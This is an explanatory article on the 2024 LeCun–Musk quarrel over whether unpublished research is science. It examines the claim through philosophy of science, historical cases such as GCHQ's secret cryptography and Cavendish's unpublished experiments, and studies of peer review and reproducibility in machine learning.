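# The 2024 dispute between Yann LeCun and Elon Musk over whether unpublished research is science

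## What did LeCun and Musk say to each other?

In the last week of May 2024, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Elon Musk, founder of the rival company xAI, argued on X, which Musk owns. The argument began with a job advertisement and moved on to what science is. LeCun wrote that research is not science unless it is published. Musk called this one of the dumbest things anyone had ever said. The journal *Nature* and several newspapers covered the exchange, and LeCun later had to clarify what he had meant.

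Philosophers and historians have long argued over versions of LeCun's claim. The claim also has a commercial side, because the companies that build the most capable AI systems decide how much of their research outsiders see.

### The two men in May 2024

LeCun, aged 63, was one of the pioneers of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. VentureBeat noted in its report on the quarrel that he co-wrote the 1989 paper that introduced convolutional neural networks while he was a researcher at Bell Labs. These networks (ConvNets for short) learn to recognise images by passing small filters across them. He had been a professor at New York University since 2003 and kept that post after joining Meta in 2013, where he founded the Fundamental AI Research laboratory, FAIR. He had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

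Musk ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He had founded the AI company xAI in 2023, and it had just raised $6 billion at a valuation of $24 billion. Its only product so far was a chatbot called Grok.

The argument about publishing was also about where researchers should want to work, because Meta and xAI were hiring from the same small pool. Tim Higgins of *The Wall Street Journal*, whose report EMEA Tribune (2024) reprinted, cited estimates that perhaps a couple of hundred people could handle some of the field's most pressing problems. The best of them could ask for $1 million a year or more. Higgins wrote that for a generation, companies such as Meta and Google had drawn researchers out of universities partly by letting them keep releasing their work publicly.

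### Preprints, peer review and reproducibility

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly, before peer review or without it. Most AI researchers post theirs on arXiv, a free online repository that the physicist Paul Ginsparg started in 1991. Moderators screen submissions only lightly, and nobody at arXiv checks whether the results are right. According to Data & Society, a research institute, the moderators look quickly for signs that an author does not know the field's literature and methods.

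Peer review is meant to provide that further check. Researchers submit their paper to a journal or, more often in computer science, to a conference. The editors or organisers send it to a few other specialists, who judge whether the work is sound and worth publishing and may ask for changes.

A result is reproducible if other people can obtain it again using the authors' description, code and data. WildML's *Replication Issues in AI research* points out that researchers often confuse this with replicability. Replicability usually means that a new, independent experiment leads to the same finding.

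"Publish" has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, a paper is published once a journal or conference has accepted it after peer review. In the broad sense, publishing means putting a result and its method where anyone can read them, whether as a preprint, a web page or public code. LeCun did not clearly separate the two senses in his posts on Tuesday 28 May, and much of the anger that followed came from readers who took him to mean the narrow one.

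### The job advertisement

Musk invited people to join xAI if they believed in its "mission of understanding the universe". He said this mission required a "maximally rigorous pursuit of the truth", whether or not the truth was popular or politically correct. The full wording is in Mind Matters' *Musk and LeCun Have a Superficial Debate About Science* (2024).

LeCun answered with an advertisement of his own. Join xAI, he wrote, if you can stand a boss who makes three sorts of claim, and he listed them:

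- The boss claims that the problem you are working on will be solved next year ("no pressure").
- He also claims that your work will kill everyone and must stop or pause ("yay, vacation for 6 months!"). This was a dig at the open letter of 2023, which Musk had signed, asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause.
- He claims to want rigorous truth but "spews crazy-ass conspiracy theories on his own social platform".

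Some later reports condensed this post into words LeCun did not use, but Gizmodo (2024) embedded a copy of the original. In a follow-up, LeCun said that he liked Musk's cars, rockets, solar panels and satellite network but disliked "his vengeful politics, his conspiracy theories, and his hype".

Musk did not respond to the mock advertisement but joined the exchange a little later, after LeCun had told another user that he was a scientist and not a business or product person. Musk remarked that LeCun was "just following orders". LeCun replied, "You don't seem to understand how research works." Musk then asked, putting "science" in quotation marks himself, "What 'science' have you done in the past 5 years?"

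LeCun posted a link to his page on Google Scholar, an index of academic papers, and wrote: "Over 80 technical papers published since January 2022. What about you?"

"That's nothing, you're going soft. Try harder!" Musk answered.

Nobody had yet proposed a definition of science. LeCun had cited a count of his papers as proof that he was doing science, and Musk had dismissed it. LeCun came closest to making an argument in another post from the holiday weekend, which VentureBeat quoted. "Technological marvels don't just pop out of the vacuum," he wrote. He said that years or decades of research make them possible, that researchers share their ideas and results through technical papers, and that without this sharing "technological progress would slow to a crawl". He was arguing that publishing helps technology advance, which leaves open whether unpublished work can be science.

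LeCun gave an example from Musk's own business, writing that every driver-assistance system now used ConvNets. Musk replied that Tesla no longer used them much. LeCun said he was curious how Tesla's Full Self-Driving software interpreted camera images in real time without them. The first round ended about there, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and Meta's AI maestro Yann LeCun almost come to blows* (2024). LeCun called the exchange "holiday fun".

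Reports differ on the day the exchange started. VentureBeat dated LeCun's mock advertisement to Sunday 26 May. *The Wall Street Journal* dated it to Monday, as did CNBC in a report reprinted in Newsio's *Meta AI chief LeCun slams Elon Musk over ‘blatantly false’ predictions* (2024). The copy that Gizmodo embedded is dated Monday 27 May.

Time zones may explain the difference in dates. Gizmodo reported that Musk had attacked WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, on the Friday before, but the copy of that post embedded by Mezha.Media (2024) is dated Saturday 25 May. The embedded dates therefore seem to be ahead of US time, and a post from Sunday evening in the United States could easily carry Monday's date. Still, 27 May is the better-supported date.

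### "Definitely not science"

LeCun and Musk argued about what counts as science on Tuesday 28 May. LeCun told another user, "Well, if it's not published, it's definitely not science," as quoted in Benzinga's *Elon Musk Mocks Meta AI Chief*. Musk responded, without giving reasons, "This is one of the dumbest things anyone has ever said."

When Musk insulted LeCun, LeCun had given only the one-line version of his theory of science, so the insult wasn't a verdict on the whole theory. LeCun gave the long version afterwards, as a rebuttal.

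LeCun began with a standard: "To qualify as Science a piece of research must be correct and reproducible." (A reader copied the sentence into a comment on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter.) To meet this standard, LeCun said, a researcher must publish a sufficiently detailed description of the work, and other specialists must check it. *Nature* summarised the requirement slightly differently, in a passage that *Does Science Demand Publication?* (McGarty, 2024) quotes at length. In that version, scientists collect research into a body of knowledge, test it for correctness and reproducibility, and then publish it. Most reports quoted LeCun's conclusion: "If you do research and don't publish, it's not Science."

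In the rest of the post, LeCun warned people who keep their work to themselves. He wrote that without peer review and reproduction, their method may well have been flawed. He said nobody would hear of the work, build on it, or turn it into new technology or products. Their effort would have been in vain, he wrote, and "you'll die bitter and forgotten".

LeCun said that a researcher who never published but managed to turn the research into a product "might die rich", but would still be "a bit bitter and largely forgotten".

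LeCun's long answer therefore made a claim about what research must be to count as science and a prediction about what happens to research, and to researchers, when the results stay private. He did not separate the two, so the obscurity of unpublished work reads almost like part of his reason for saying it isn't science.

Musk replied to LeCun, who is French, with a picture of Pepé Le Pew, the cartoon skunk with a French accent, captioned "my honest reaction".

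### The clarification

Others said more than Musk did. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, complained of "extreme arrogance and elitism". Marcus called the claim ridiculous in *Elon Musk 1, Yann LeCun 1, Humanity*. McGarty thought LeCun was demanding peer-reviewed publications.

LeCun then wrote another post, in which he separated what he was saying from what he was not. He disowned four positions that critics had read into his words:

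- **PhDs.** He was not saying that a person needs a doctorate to do science.
- **Journals.** He was not saying that research counts as published only when a journal or conference has accepted it.
- **Engineering.** He was not saying that engineering is not science.
- **Formal papers.** He was not saying that a result has to take the form of a conventional paper at all.

"What I *AM* saying", LeCun continued in the text reprinted by EMEA Tribune, is that "science progresses through the collision of ideas, verification, analysis, reproduction, and improvements". He added that research will "likely have no impact" if its author does not publish it "in some way".

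LeCun's clarification differs from his long answer mainly on peer review. On Tuesday he had said that research becomes science partly through checking by other specialists. In the clarification, he no longer requires formal acceptance, and publication in the broad sense is enough, so an arXiv preprint or a clear web page with the code attached would qualify. He still lists verification and reproduction, but anyone interested in the work can now do this checking publicly after its release.

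LeCun still demanded that researchers make their work public, but he softened his prediction about obscurity. He replaced "No one will ever hear about your work" with the claim that such work would probably lack impact, and he no longer mentioned bitterness or dying.

It is less clear whether LeCun kept his definition of science. In the positive half of his clarification, he describes how science advances as a collective activity, but he neither repeats nor withdraws his claim that unpublished research is not science. A reader could take the clarification as replacing Tuesday's claim, leaving only a point about influence, or as explaining what he meant by "publish". On the second reading, the original claim still stands, but with a much lower bar for what counts as published.

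### The last exchanges

On Sunday 2 June, LeCun posted his general opinion of Musk. The post, as embedded in Entireweb's *Elon Musk Is Feuding With Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun* (2024), begins with praise. LeCun said he liked Musk's cars (he owned two Teslas), rockets, solar energy systems and satellites, and added, "I also like his positions on open source and patents." xAI had made the model behind Grok publicly available that March.

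LeCun then turned to his disagreements with Musk, starting with how Musk treated his scientists. He argued that research needs publication and openness to advance. *Meta’s AI Chief Is in the Middle of a Public Clash* (Shibu, 2024) quotes him as writing, "Secrecy hampers progress and discourages talents from joining the effort." This was a practical argument against companies withholding their methods or results from outsiders, and it did not depend on what the word "science" means.

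LeCun also accused Musk of "blatantly false predictions", including that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as a person in all areas, would arrive the next year, and that a million robotaxis would be on the road by 2020. Shibu noted that Musk had made both forecasts. Musk had said that April that such AI would come "probably next year, within two years", and he had promised the robotaxis on a call with investors in 2019.

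LeCun had also looked up Musk's publication record. Google Scholar listed one technical paper, a 2019 article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* about Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. Musk was the lead author, and the second author was "Neuralink", a collective name for the company's scientists. LeCun wrote that he was sure those scientists were "super happy about that", and that he hoped "they won't die bitter and forgotten".

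Musk did not answer the points about secrecy. On the same Sunday, he posted a meme parodying LeCun's posts, with a caption wishing that "Yan Lecan't" would stop sending him this sort of thing.

On Monday 3 June Musk wrote that LeCun had been "out of touch with AI for a long time", as Newsio reported, and unfollowed him on X. By then the two were arguing about Anthony Fauci, the former US government infectious-disease scientist, who testified before Congress that day. Musk wanted Fauci prosecuted. LeCun guessed that Musk had unfollowed him for defending Fauci.

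## Does research have to be published to count as science?

LeCun's long post of 28 May 2024 ran together three claims that need different kinds of evidence:

- The definitional claim: unpublished research is not science, however good it is.
- The knowledge claim: nobody can know that unpublished research is correct.
- The influence claim: unpublished research will have no effect on later science or technology.

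Historical cases can refute the claims about knowledge and influence, but the definitional claim is harder to refute because it depends partly on what people want to use the word "science" for.

### LeCun's argument, step by step

LeCun didn't number his premises, but his post supports something like this:

1. Research is science only if it is correct and reproducible.
2. Nobody can establish that research is correct and reproducible until other specialists have checked it.
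3. Other specialists can check research only if its author has published a detailed enough description.
4. Therefore, unpublished research is not science.

The conclusion does not follow, because step 1 is about what is true of the research, while steps 2 and 3 are about what people can establish. An unpublished result can still be correct and reproducible. It follows only that nobody can tell whether unpublished research is science. For LeCun's conclusion to follow, step 1 would have to be that research is science only once other people have shown it to be correct and reproducible.

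With that repair the argument is valid, but its first step is very hard to believe. If science has to be correct, "scientific error" is a contradiction in terms. The philosophers Bright and Heesen (2023) observe in *To be Scientific is to be Communist* that nobody wants to call Newtonian physics unscientific just because a better theory replaced it. The same goes for phlogiston theory, the 18th-century idea that burning objects give off a special substance.

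LeCun would do better to drop the requirement that research be correct and ask only that other people be able to check it. Whether unpublished research counts as science would then depend on who those people are and what "published" means.

During the quarrel, the physicist and science populariser Sabine Hossenfelder distinguished publishing in journals from making work public. According to *Does Science Require Publication?*, a post by the physicist Matt von Hippel on his blog 4 gravitons, she said that working scientists usually have to publish in journals in practice, but that science does not require it in principle. She thought making the work public was still entirely necessary. LeCun took the same position in his clarification.

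### The critics' objections

Marcus agreed with LeCun's opening standard, that science must be correct and reproducible, but objected to what LeCun said next. He thought LeCun had confused discovery with publication. Researchers earn jobs and reputations with papers, but the papers report discoveries that have already been made. Marcus added, crediting the biologist Colin Wright, that plenty of science goes on inside companies.

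He also complained that much published work isn't very good science. That is true, but LeCun had called publication necessary for science and never said it was enough.

Luckey's charge of elitism depends heavily on what LeCun meant by "publish". Counting only journal papers would favour people with university posts and the time to satisfy referees, but counting any clear public description would include amateurs who post their work online. Openness has worked against snobbery before. The sociologist Robert Merton recounts that the Royal Society of London wanted to keep out John Graunt, a tradesman who had pioneered the statistical study of populations, but King Charles II told the Society to admit any more such tradesmen it found.

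Part of Luckey's complaint holds even if "publish" includes posting work on a free website. His company builds weapons, and engineers in that business often cannot disclose their work at all. LeCun had told such people that they were not doing science and would be forgotten.

Andrew Oh-Willeke, a reader of von Hippel's post, pointed out that all research is unpublished while people are doing it. Some teams hold results back for months or analyse data that stay encrypted until the last moment. Oh-Willeke argued that if a long delay does not stop the work from being science, then publication cannot be what makes it science.

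Von Hippel replied that "science" describes what a community does systematically, so it makes little sense to apply the word to one person's single act. In his view, a delay in publication matters little unless it lasts for lifetimes. This answers the problem about timing, but it gives up LeCun's original definition, which applied to individual pieces of research.

### Alchemists and closed communities

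Von Hippel was nonetheless defending LeCun. He thought any good explanation of why science has worked so well had to include making results public. Alchemists gained some valuable insights into the materials that chemists later studied, but they feared what their knowledge might do. They wrote almost entirely in code, so they could not build on each other's progress. Knowledge began to accumulate when natural philosophers wrote to each other as clearly as they could.

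The example supports the claim about influence well, but it gives weaker support to a definition of science that requires publication, because some of the same people published some of their work and kept other work secret. Robert Boyle, one of the founders of modern chemistry, published detailed accounts of his experiments on air but recorded much of his alchemy in cipher.

Von Hippel then conceded, in what he admitted was a partial contradiction, that people can do science within a closed community if its members report their results to one another. He added that the work will go more slowly than it would with the whole world taking part. This concession undoes step 3 of LeCun's argument, because specialists inside the community can check a description that the public never sees. The remaining question is how many competent people can examine the work and how free they are to say that it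 is wrong.

### Merton's norm and Popper's island

*The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) gives the classic account of sharing as a rule of scientific life. It lists four "institutional imperatives" that scientists feel bound to follow. One is "communism", meaning that the community owns discoveries in common. A discoverer may claim recognition, perhaps by having a law named after him, but has no right to control how others use the result. The rule requires "full and open communication" and forbids secrecy. It also suits ambitious scientists, since they get recognition only if they publish.

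Scientists still say that they believe in this. Bright and Heesen cite surveys in which support for the sharing norm ranges up to 95%.

LeCun could cite Merton in partial support. Merton notes that people use "science" to mean a set of methods, the stock of knowledge those methods have produced, the values that govern scientists, or some mixture of these, and he says his essay is about the values. A secret experiment can use scientific methods even though it adds nothing to the common stock of knowledge and violates the values. Merton calls a man who keeps his discoveries private "a scientist who does not communicate", and the rule against secrecy applies to him because he is a scientist.

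Karl Popper went further than Merton and argued that scientific method itself requires other people. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he imagined Robinson Crusoe building laboratories and observatories on his island and writing many papers, with results that happen to match those of scientists elsewhere. Popper denied that this was fully science, because Crusoe has nobody to check his results or correct the prejudices that come from his own history. Crusoe also never has to explain his work to someone who has not done it, which Popper thought was the only way to learn clear and reasoned communication. Popper considered Crusoe's success nearly as accidental as that of a clairvoyant who had dreamed the right answers.

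Popper explains the reasoning behind the example in a passage reproduced in Idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016). He writes that objectivity comes from the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" and cannot come from one person's effort to be fair. Scientists criticise each other freely and settle disputes by appealing to experiences that anyone who takes the trouble can repeat. In *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, the economist David (2003) gives a similar reason for rapid disclosure: other researchers can then discard unreliable findings and combine the reliable ones with what they already know.

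Popper's comparison with a clairvoyant seems too harsh. Crusoe got the right answers because he ran experiments, and a failed experiment can correct him even without a colleague. The more serious problem for LeCun is that Popper requires critics, who don't have to be the public. One well-trained, argumentative companion on the island would answer much of Popper's objection, even if Crusoe published nothing.

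### Two attempts to draw the line at disclosure

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David made disclosure the boundary of science. Their *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985) rejects several familiar ways to distinguish scientific from technological research, including how abstract or practical the knowledge is and who pays for it. They developed their alternative in a 1994 paper, which AcaWiki's *Toward a new economics of science* describes as an attempt to analyze the reputation-based rewards of science.

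On their account, scientists and technologists work under different rules about disclosure and reward. Scientists get credit for being the first to announce a result, so they have to reveal what they found to claim it. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) later wrote that science treats knowledge as a pure public good and uses the rule of priority to encourage disclosure. Technologists are rewarded with the profit from their inventions, which they usually protect from rivals through secrecy or patents. The same chemist could do either science or technology with the same equipment, depending on which rules applied to the work.

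This is closer to LeCun's slogan than anything in Merton or Popper. But Dasgupta and David were classifying institutions, and calling work "technology" in their scheme doesn't imply that it is unreliable or that its author will be forgotten. The scheme also doesn't clearly classify someone who neither shares a result nor tries to profit from it. Henry Cavendish, for example, did neither with most of his work on electricity.

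Bright and Heesen come closest to defending the definitional claim itself. They begin with commercial research, mainly in the drug industry. Companies have business reasons to hide results: to stay ahead of competitors, protect a production process, or suppress bad news about a product. Bright and Heesen review evidence that firms have published selectively, designed studies to get the answers they wanted, and spread doubt about the harm from smoking and fossil fuels. They admit that university researchers also cut corners, but argue that academic life depends on the incentive to share, whereas sharing is incidental in a company. In their view, calling both activities "science" gives industry a reputation it has not earned.

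Bright and Heesen propose that a claim is scientific to the extent that its authors make it properly available to the scientific community and do not use property rights to stop others from using or evaluating it. Alchemists fail this test because they hide their work. Cranks share theirs eagerly but also fail, because they don't accept that anyone else has a right to judge it. Openly shared work in history or literary studies passes, so this definition of science is much broader than the usual English one. A company's openly shared paper can also pass.

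The proposal supports LeCun's definition but not his reasons for it. Bright and Heesen say that sharing work does not guarantee its quality. They also say that they chose the sharing norm largely because it lets them criticise commercial research, and that they have no conclusive argument for it. Someone who already thinks that good science happens in closed company laboratories has little reason to change their mind.

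Much of the damage they describe also comes from partial publication, when a firm publishes the favourable trials and withholds the rest. A laboratory that published nothing would not distort the scientific literature in this way.

### The secret invention of public-key cryptography

The work of three mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is an unusually clear test case for whether research has to be published to count as science, because outsiders later made the same discoveries and published them.

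Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armies and governments spent much effort delivering keys safely. In a January 1970 paper, James Ellis of GCHQ argued that sharing a secret key was avoidable in principle. The receiver could announce a method for locking messages and keep the method for unlocking them private. Ellis did not know how to build such a system.

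In 1973 Clifford Cocks, who had recently joined GCHQ, found an encryption method in which the receiver picks two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and announces only their product, *n*. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power *n*, divides the result by *n* and transmits the remainder. Anyone who knows *p* and *q* can recover the message with a short calculation. An eavesdropper who knows only *n* would have to split it into its prime factors or find some other route, and nobody knew a fast way to do either for large numbers. Early in 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson wrote up a related method by which two people can agree on a secret key over an open line.

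All of this stayed classified. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the general idea and a key-agreement method essentially the same as Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT announced the system now called RSA. It works like Cocks's, except that the receiver chooses the power instead of using *n*, so Cocks's version is a special case of RSA. GCHQ acknowledged its own work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

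Cocks's note is a difficult case for LeCun's definition. If the definition is right, the note was not science in 1973 and became science 24 years later, although its text had not changed. A follower of Dasgupta and David can accept this and say that the note entered the institution of science in 1997. But it would be odd to say that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman did science in 1977 and that Cocks, who had much the same mathematics but was not allowed to tell anyone, had not done science in 1973.

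As for the knowledge claim, GCHQ's mathematicians did check each other's work. Williamson developed his own method after failing to find a flaw in Cocks's. The proof that the receiver recovers the right message is a short piece of number theory, and a few competent readers can be certain of it.

The security of GCHQ's encryption system rested on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, which nobody had proved, so confidence in it had to come from many clever people trying to break it and failing. GCHQ had only a few people who could try, but anyone could after RSA became public in 1977. The inventors of RSA issued a public challenge based on a 129-digit number, which a team with some 600 volunteers finally factored in 1994. LeCun's point about outside scrutiny is therefore strong when the evidence for a claim is a record of failed attacks.

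The claim about influence is the best supported of the three. GCHQ judged the methods impractical on the computers of the day and made little use of them at first. The systems that came to protect online payments descend from the published papers. Diffie and Hellman also saw that the idea could produce digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, something the GCHQ papers had not proposed. When Diffie visited Ellis in 1982, Ellis would say only that the outsiders had done much more with the idea than GCHQ had.

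GCHQ could read the Stanford and MIT papers, but their authors could not read GCHQ's. *The Public Cost of Private Science*, an article in Nautilus by the philosopher Cailin O'Connor, describes the same imbalance between companies and universities today. One biomedical researcher told her about wanting to know whether drug companies had been able to replicate various findings, which the companies may well know already.

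### The Manhattan Project and Cavendish's papers

Several people on X offered the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as a counterexample to LeCun. Von Hippel first responded that the project wasn't science, because the Soviet Union had to start mostly from scratch, apart from some smuggled secrets. This understates the smuggling. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, followed that design closely. The Soviet programme is better evidence that disclosure, even illegal disclosure, speeds up work.

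The Manhattan Project as a whole counts against LeCun's view. Its laboratories employed many of the best physicists alive, who wrote reports for each other and argued over them. The test explosion of July 1945 showed that the plutonium design worked, although it could not confirm every part of the theory behind it. Few research projects have had more influence, and this one was influential before its methods were public.

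Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues sent a report on their discovery of plutonium to *Physical Review* in January 1941. The journal published it in 1946, after the discovery had been used to build an atomic bomb. There is little reason to accept a definition under which the report became science only when it was published.

Cavendish, an English aristocrat who died in 1810, is about as close to Popper's Crusoe as a real scientist gets. He published important work on gases and on the density of the Earth but left most of his electrical experiments in manuscript. In the early 1770s he put a metal globe inside a hollow metal shell, connected the two, and electrified the shell. When he removed the shell, he detected no charge on the globe. He concluded that electric force weakens with the square of the distance, and that the exponent could not differ from 2 by more than about 0.02. He later found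 that current is proportional to voltage by comparing the shocks he gave himself.

Hardly anyone knew of Henry Cavendish's unpublished work on electricity when Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the law of electric force in 1785 and Georg Ohm published the law of current in 1827. Both laws are named after the men who published them. The University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts how Merton used Cavendish as evidence that discoveries do not depend on one particular mind, since other people made many of his again. This supports LeCun on influence, because Cavendish's secret work changed very little and others had to repeat it. Merton also quotes Aldous Huxley's view that such a man seems "selfish and anti-social".

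James Clerk Maxwell edited Cavendish's manuscripts and published them in 1879. At Cambridge, he and a colleague repeated the globe experiment with better instruments and confirmed the result far more precisely. Cavendish's experiment had therefore been correct and reproducible for a century before anyone else could find that out.

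## Do publication and peer review make results reliable?

Cavendish turned out to be right, but LeCun's practical case for publishing is about researchers who are wrong and have nobody to tell them. In December 2022, a year and a half before his dispute with Musk, he wrote on Twitter that FAIR told its scientists to publish partly because it made results more reliable and reduced self-delusion. In a later podcast interview, he said he had often seen company laboratories get excited about an internal project without realising that people elsewhere were doing better.

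Publishing could make results more reliable in two ways. Researchers who expect strangers to read their work may check it more carefully before releasing it, and outside readers may then find mistakes that everyone in the laboratory missed. A preprint would provide both benefits, as LeCun accepted in his clarification.

His podcast example is weaker than it looks, because a lab that publishes nothing can still read other labs' papers and learn that it has fallen behind. But it has no outsider insisting that it compare its work with theirs.

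Outsiders cannot test LeCun's argument directly, because they cannot count the errors in research that companies kept secret and compare them with those in published research. Researchers have instead measured how many mistakes survive in published work and how well referees and readers find them.

### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, tested their own referees. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each paper to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 programme, describe the design and results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, without telling the committees, and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

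| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected if committees accepted the same share at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other turned down | about half | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but a second run of either conference would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 2021 total includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the disagreement rate rises to 26.6%, nearly the same as in 2014, although submissions had grown more than fivefold.

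Most of this disagreement was probably about merit. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for how harshly each reviewer marked, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that the paper's other reviewers did not share. In 2021 the organisers accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless somebody had found a fatal flaw. They rejected only four papers for such a flaw after one committee had accepted them. In two other cases the committees could not agree whether a flaw was fatal.

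The experiments therefore show that acceptance is partly luck, but they provide little evidence about whether referees catch mistakes. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a more direct test, an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which the organisers planted a flaw and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. LeCun warned in his long post that without peer review a researcher's method may well be flawed, but this experiment suggests that peer review may well miss such flaws.

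Referees seem to be better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones. Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations seven years later and found that reviewers' scores did not predict how often other researchers cited the accepted papers. Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to other outlets, those with higher scores tended to receive more citations.

### Errors that referees cannot see

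Readers cannot detect some mistakes from the paper alone. Researchers train a machine learning model on one set of data and then measure its accuracy on a separate test set. If information about the test set gets into the training, a mistake called data leakage, the model looks more accurate than it is.

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected reviews of leakage from fields that had adopted machine learning and counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields. They also examined civil war prediction, where several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method.

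The data on countries had gaps, which the researchers had filled with estimates. One study did this for the training and test data together, so the estimates carried information from one to the other. In another study, the model's inputs included proxies for the outcome it was supposed to predict. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression. They needed the code and data to find these errors, which nobody could have found by reading the papers.

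By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers with errors, across 30 fields. It includes only known cases, so it does not give the error rate for science as a whole. One review on the list found problems in 156 of 171 papers that applied machine learning to law.

In 2020, *Nature* published a cancer paper that gathered more than 600 citations before anyone discovered leakage in it, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*. Publication eventually exposed the error, as LeCun would predict, but it took about three years, and *Nature*'s referees had missed the error. The leakage cases are much better evidence for publication in the broad sense, with code and data attached, than for peer review.

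### Can other people repeat the work?

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to reproduce 30 highly cited AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight because they could not get the data or hardware. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the remaining 22 and reproduced half of them at least in part. These included six of the seven studies that had shared both code and data, and five of the 15 that had shared only data. Messy or badly documented code did not seem to make reproduction much less likely.

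Sharing code and data has since become far more common. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyze 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64% over the same years.

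That estimate is less certain than its sample size suggests, because Coakley and colleagues did not rerun any of the experiments. For 2024, they multiplied the 64% of papers with code and data by Gundersen's success rate of 86%, multiplied the 27% with open data alone by 33%, and added the results. Both success rates come from Gundersen's 22 attempts, all on much older papers.

Researchers had begun to share more before the conferences introduced formal rules, and those rules do not seem to have driven the change. Four of the five conferences introduced checklists that ask authors about code, data and experimental details, and the fifth began inviting an optional statement, but Coakley and colleagues found no evidence that documentation improved faster afterwards. From 2018 onwards, papers with at least one author from industry documented their methods more fully than purely academic ones.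 This may be because companies had become more selective and mainly released work that no longer gave them a competitive advantage.

Documentation has improved, but mistakes have not become less common. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built from OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 published AI papers. The average number of mistakes it flagged per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Human experts examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263. Most of the mistakes were minor, but the checker flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 31% of the NeurIPS papers.

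### Too many papers for the referees

Conferences also have to review far more papers than they did in 2021. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2026) reported that its submissions had grown by 68% in a year and its number of reviewers by 18%. Hiemstra (2026), a computer scientist, put the number of submissions to ICLR's 2027 conference at 60,000 and shared a claim that this was more than all earlier years combined.

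Many reviewers now use AI for some of the work. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which some reviewers could not use language models and others could use them for limited tasks, such as understanding a paper or polishing their prose. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using one anyway. The policy made almost no difference to the acceptance rate, which was 27.0% under one policy and 26.5% under the other.

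Two recent studies suggest that AI can review papers well. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews scored higher on every measure they could construct. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well partly by flagging a large number of supposed errors.

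AI tools that check papers weaken LeCun's argument a little, since a laboratory can run them without publishing anything. Google has offered conference authors a private AI check before they submit. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that among ICML authors with theoretical results who answered a survey, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. They had not found these gaps themselves, even though they were about to show their work to expert referees.

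### What "over 80 papers" shows

LeCun had cited over 80 technical papers since January 2022 to Musk as evidence of his science. Marcus thought Musk should have asked whether any of them mattered, since publishing a paper is not necessarily progress. He could not think offhand of an important recent paper by LeCun that others had independently validated.

Jeffrey Funk, who wrote the Mind Matters article on the quarrel, objected to counting papers at all and thought LeCun should have described his specific advances instead. He gave the example of the biochemist Katalin Karikó, who found with Drew Weissman that chemically altered RNA could avoid setting off the body's inflammatory defences. This later made mRNA vaccines practical. In 2005, *Nature* rejected their main paper within 24 hours, and *Science* and *Cell* rejected it too. Editors repeatedly called the work incremental. Karikó and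 Weissman won the Nobel Prize for it in 2023.

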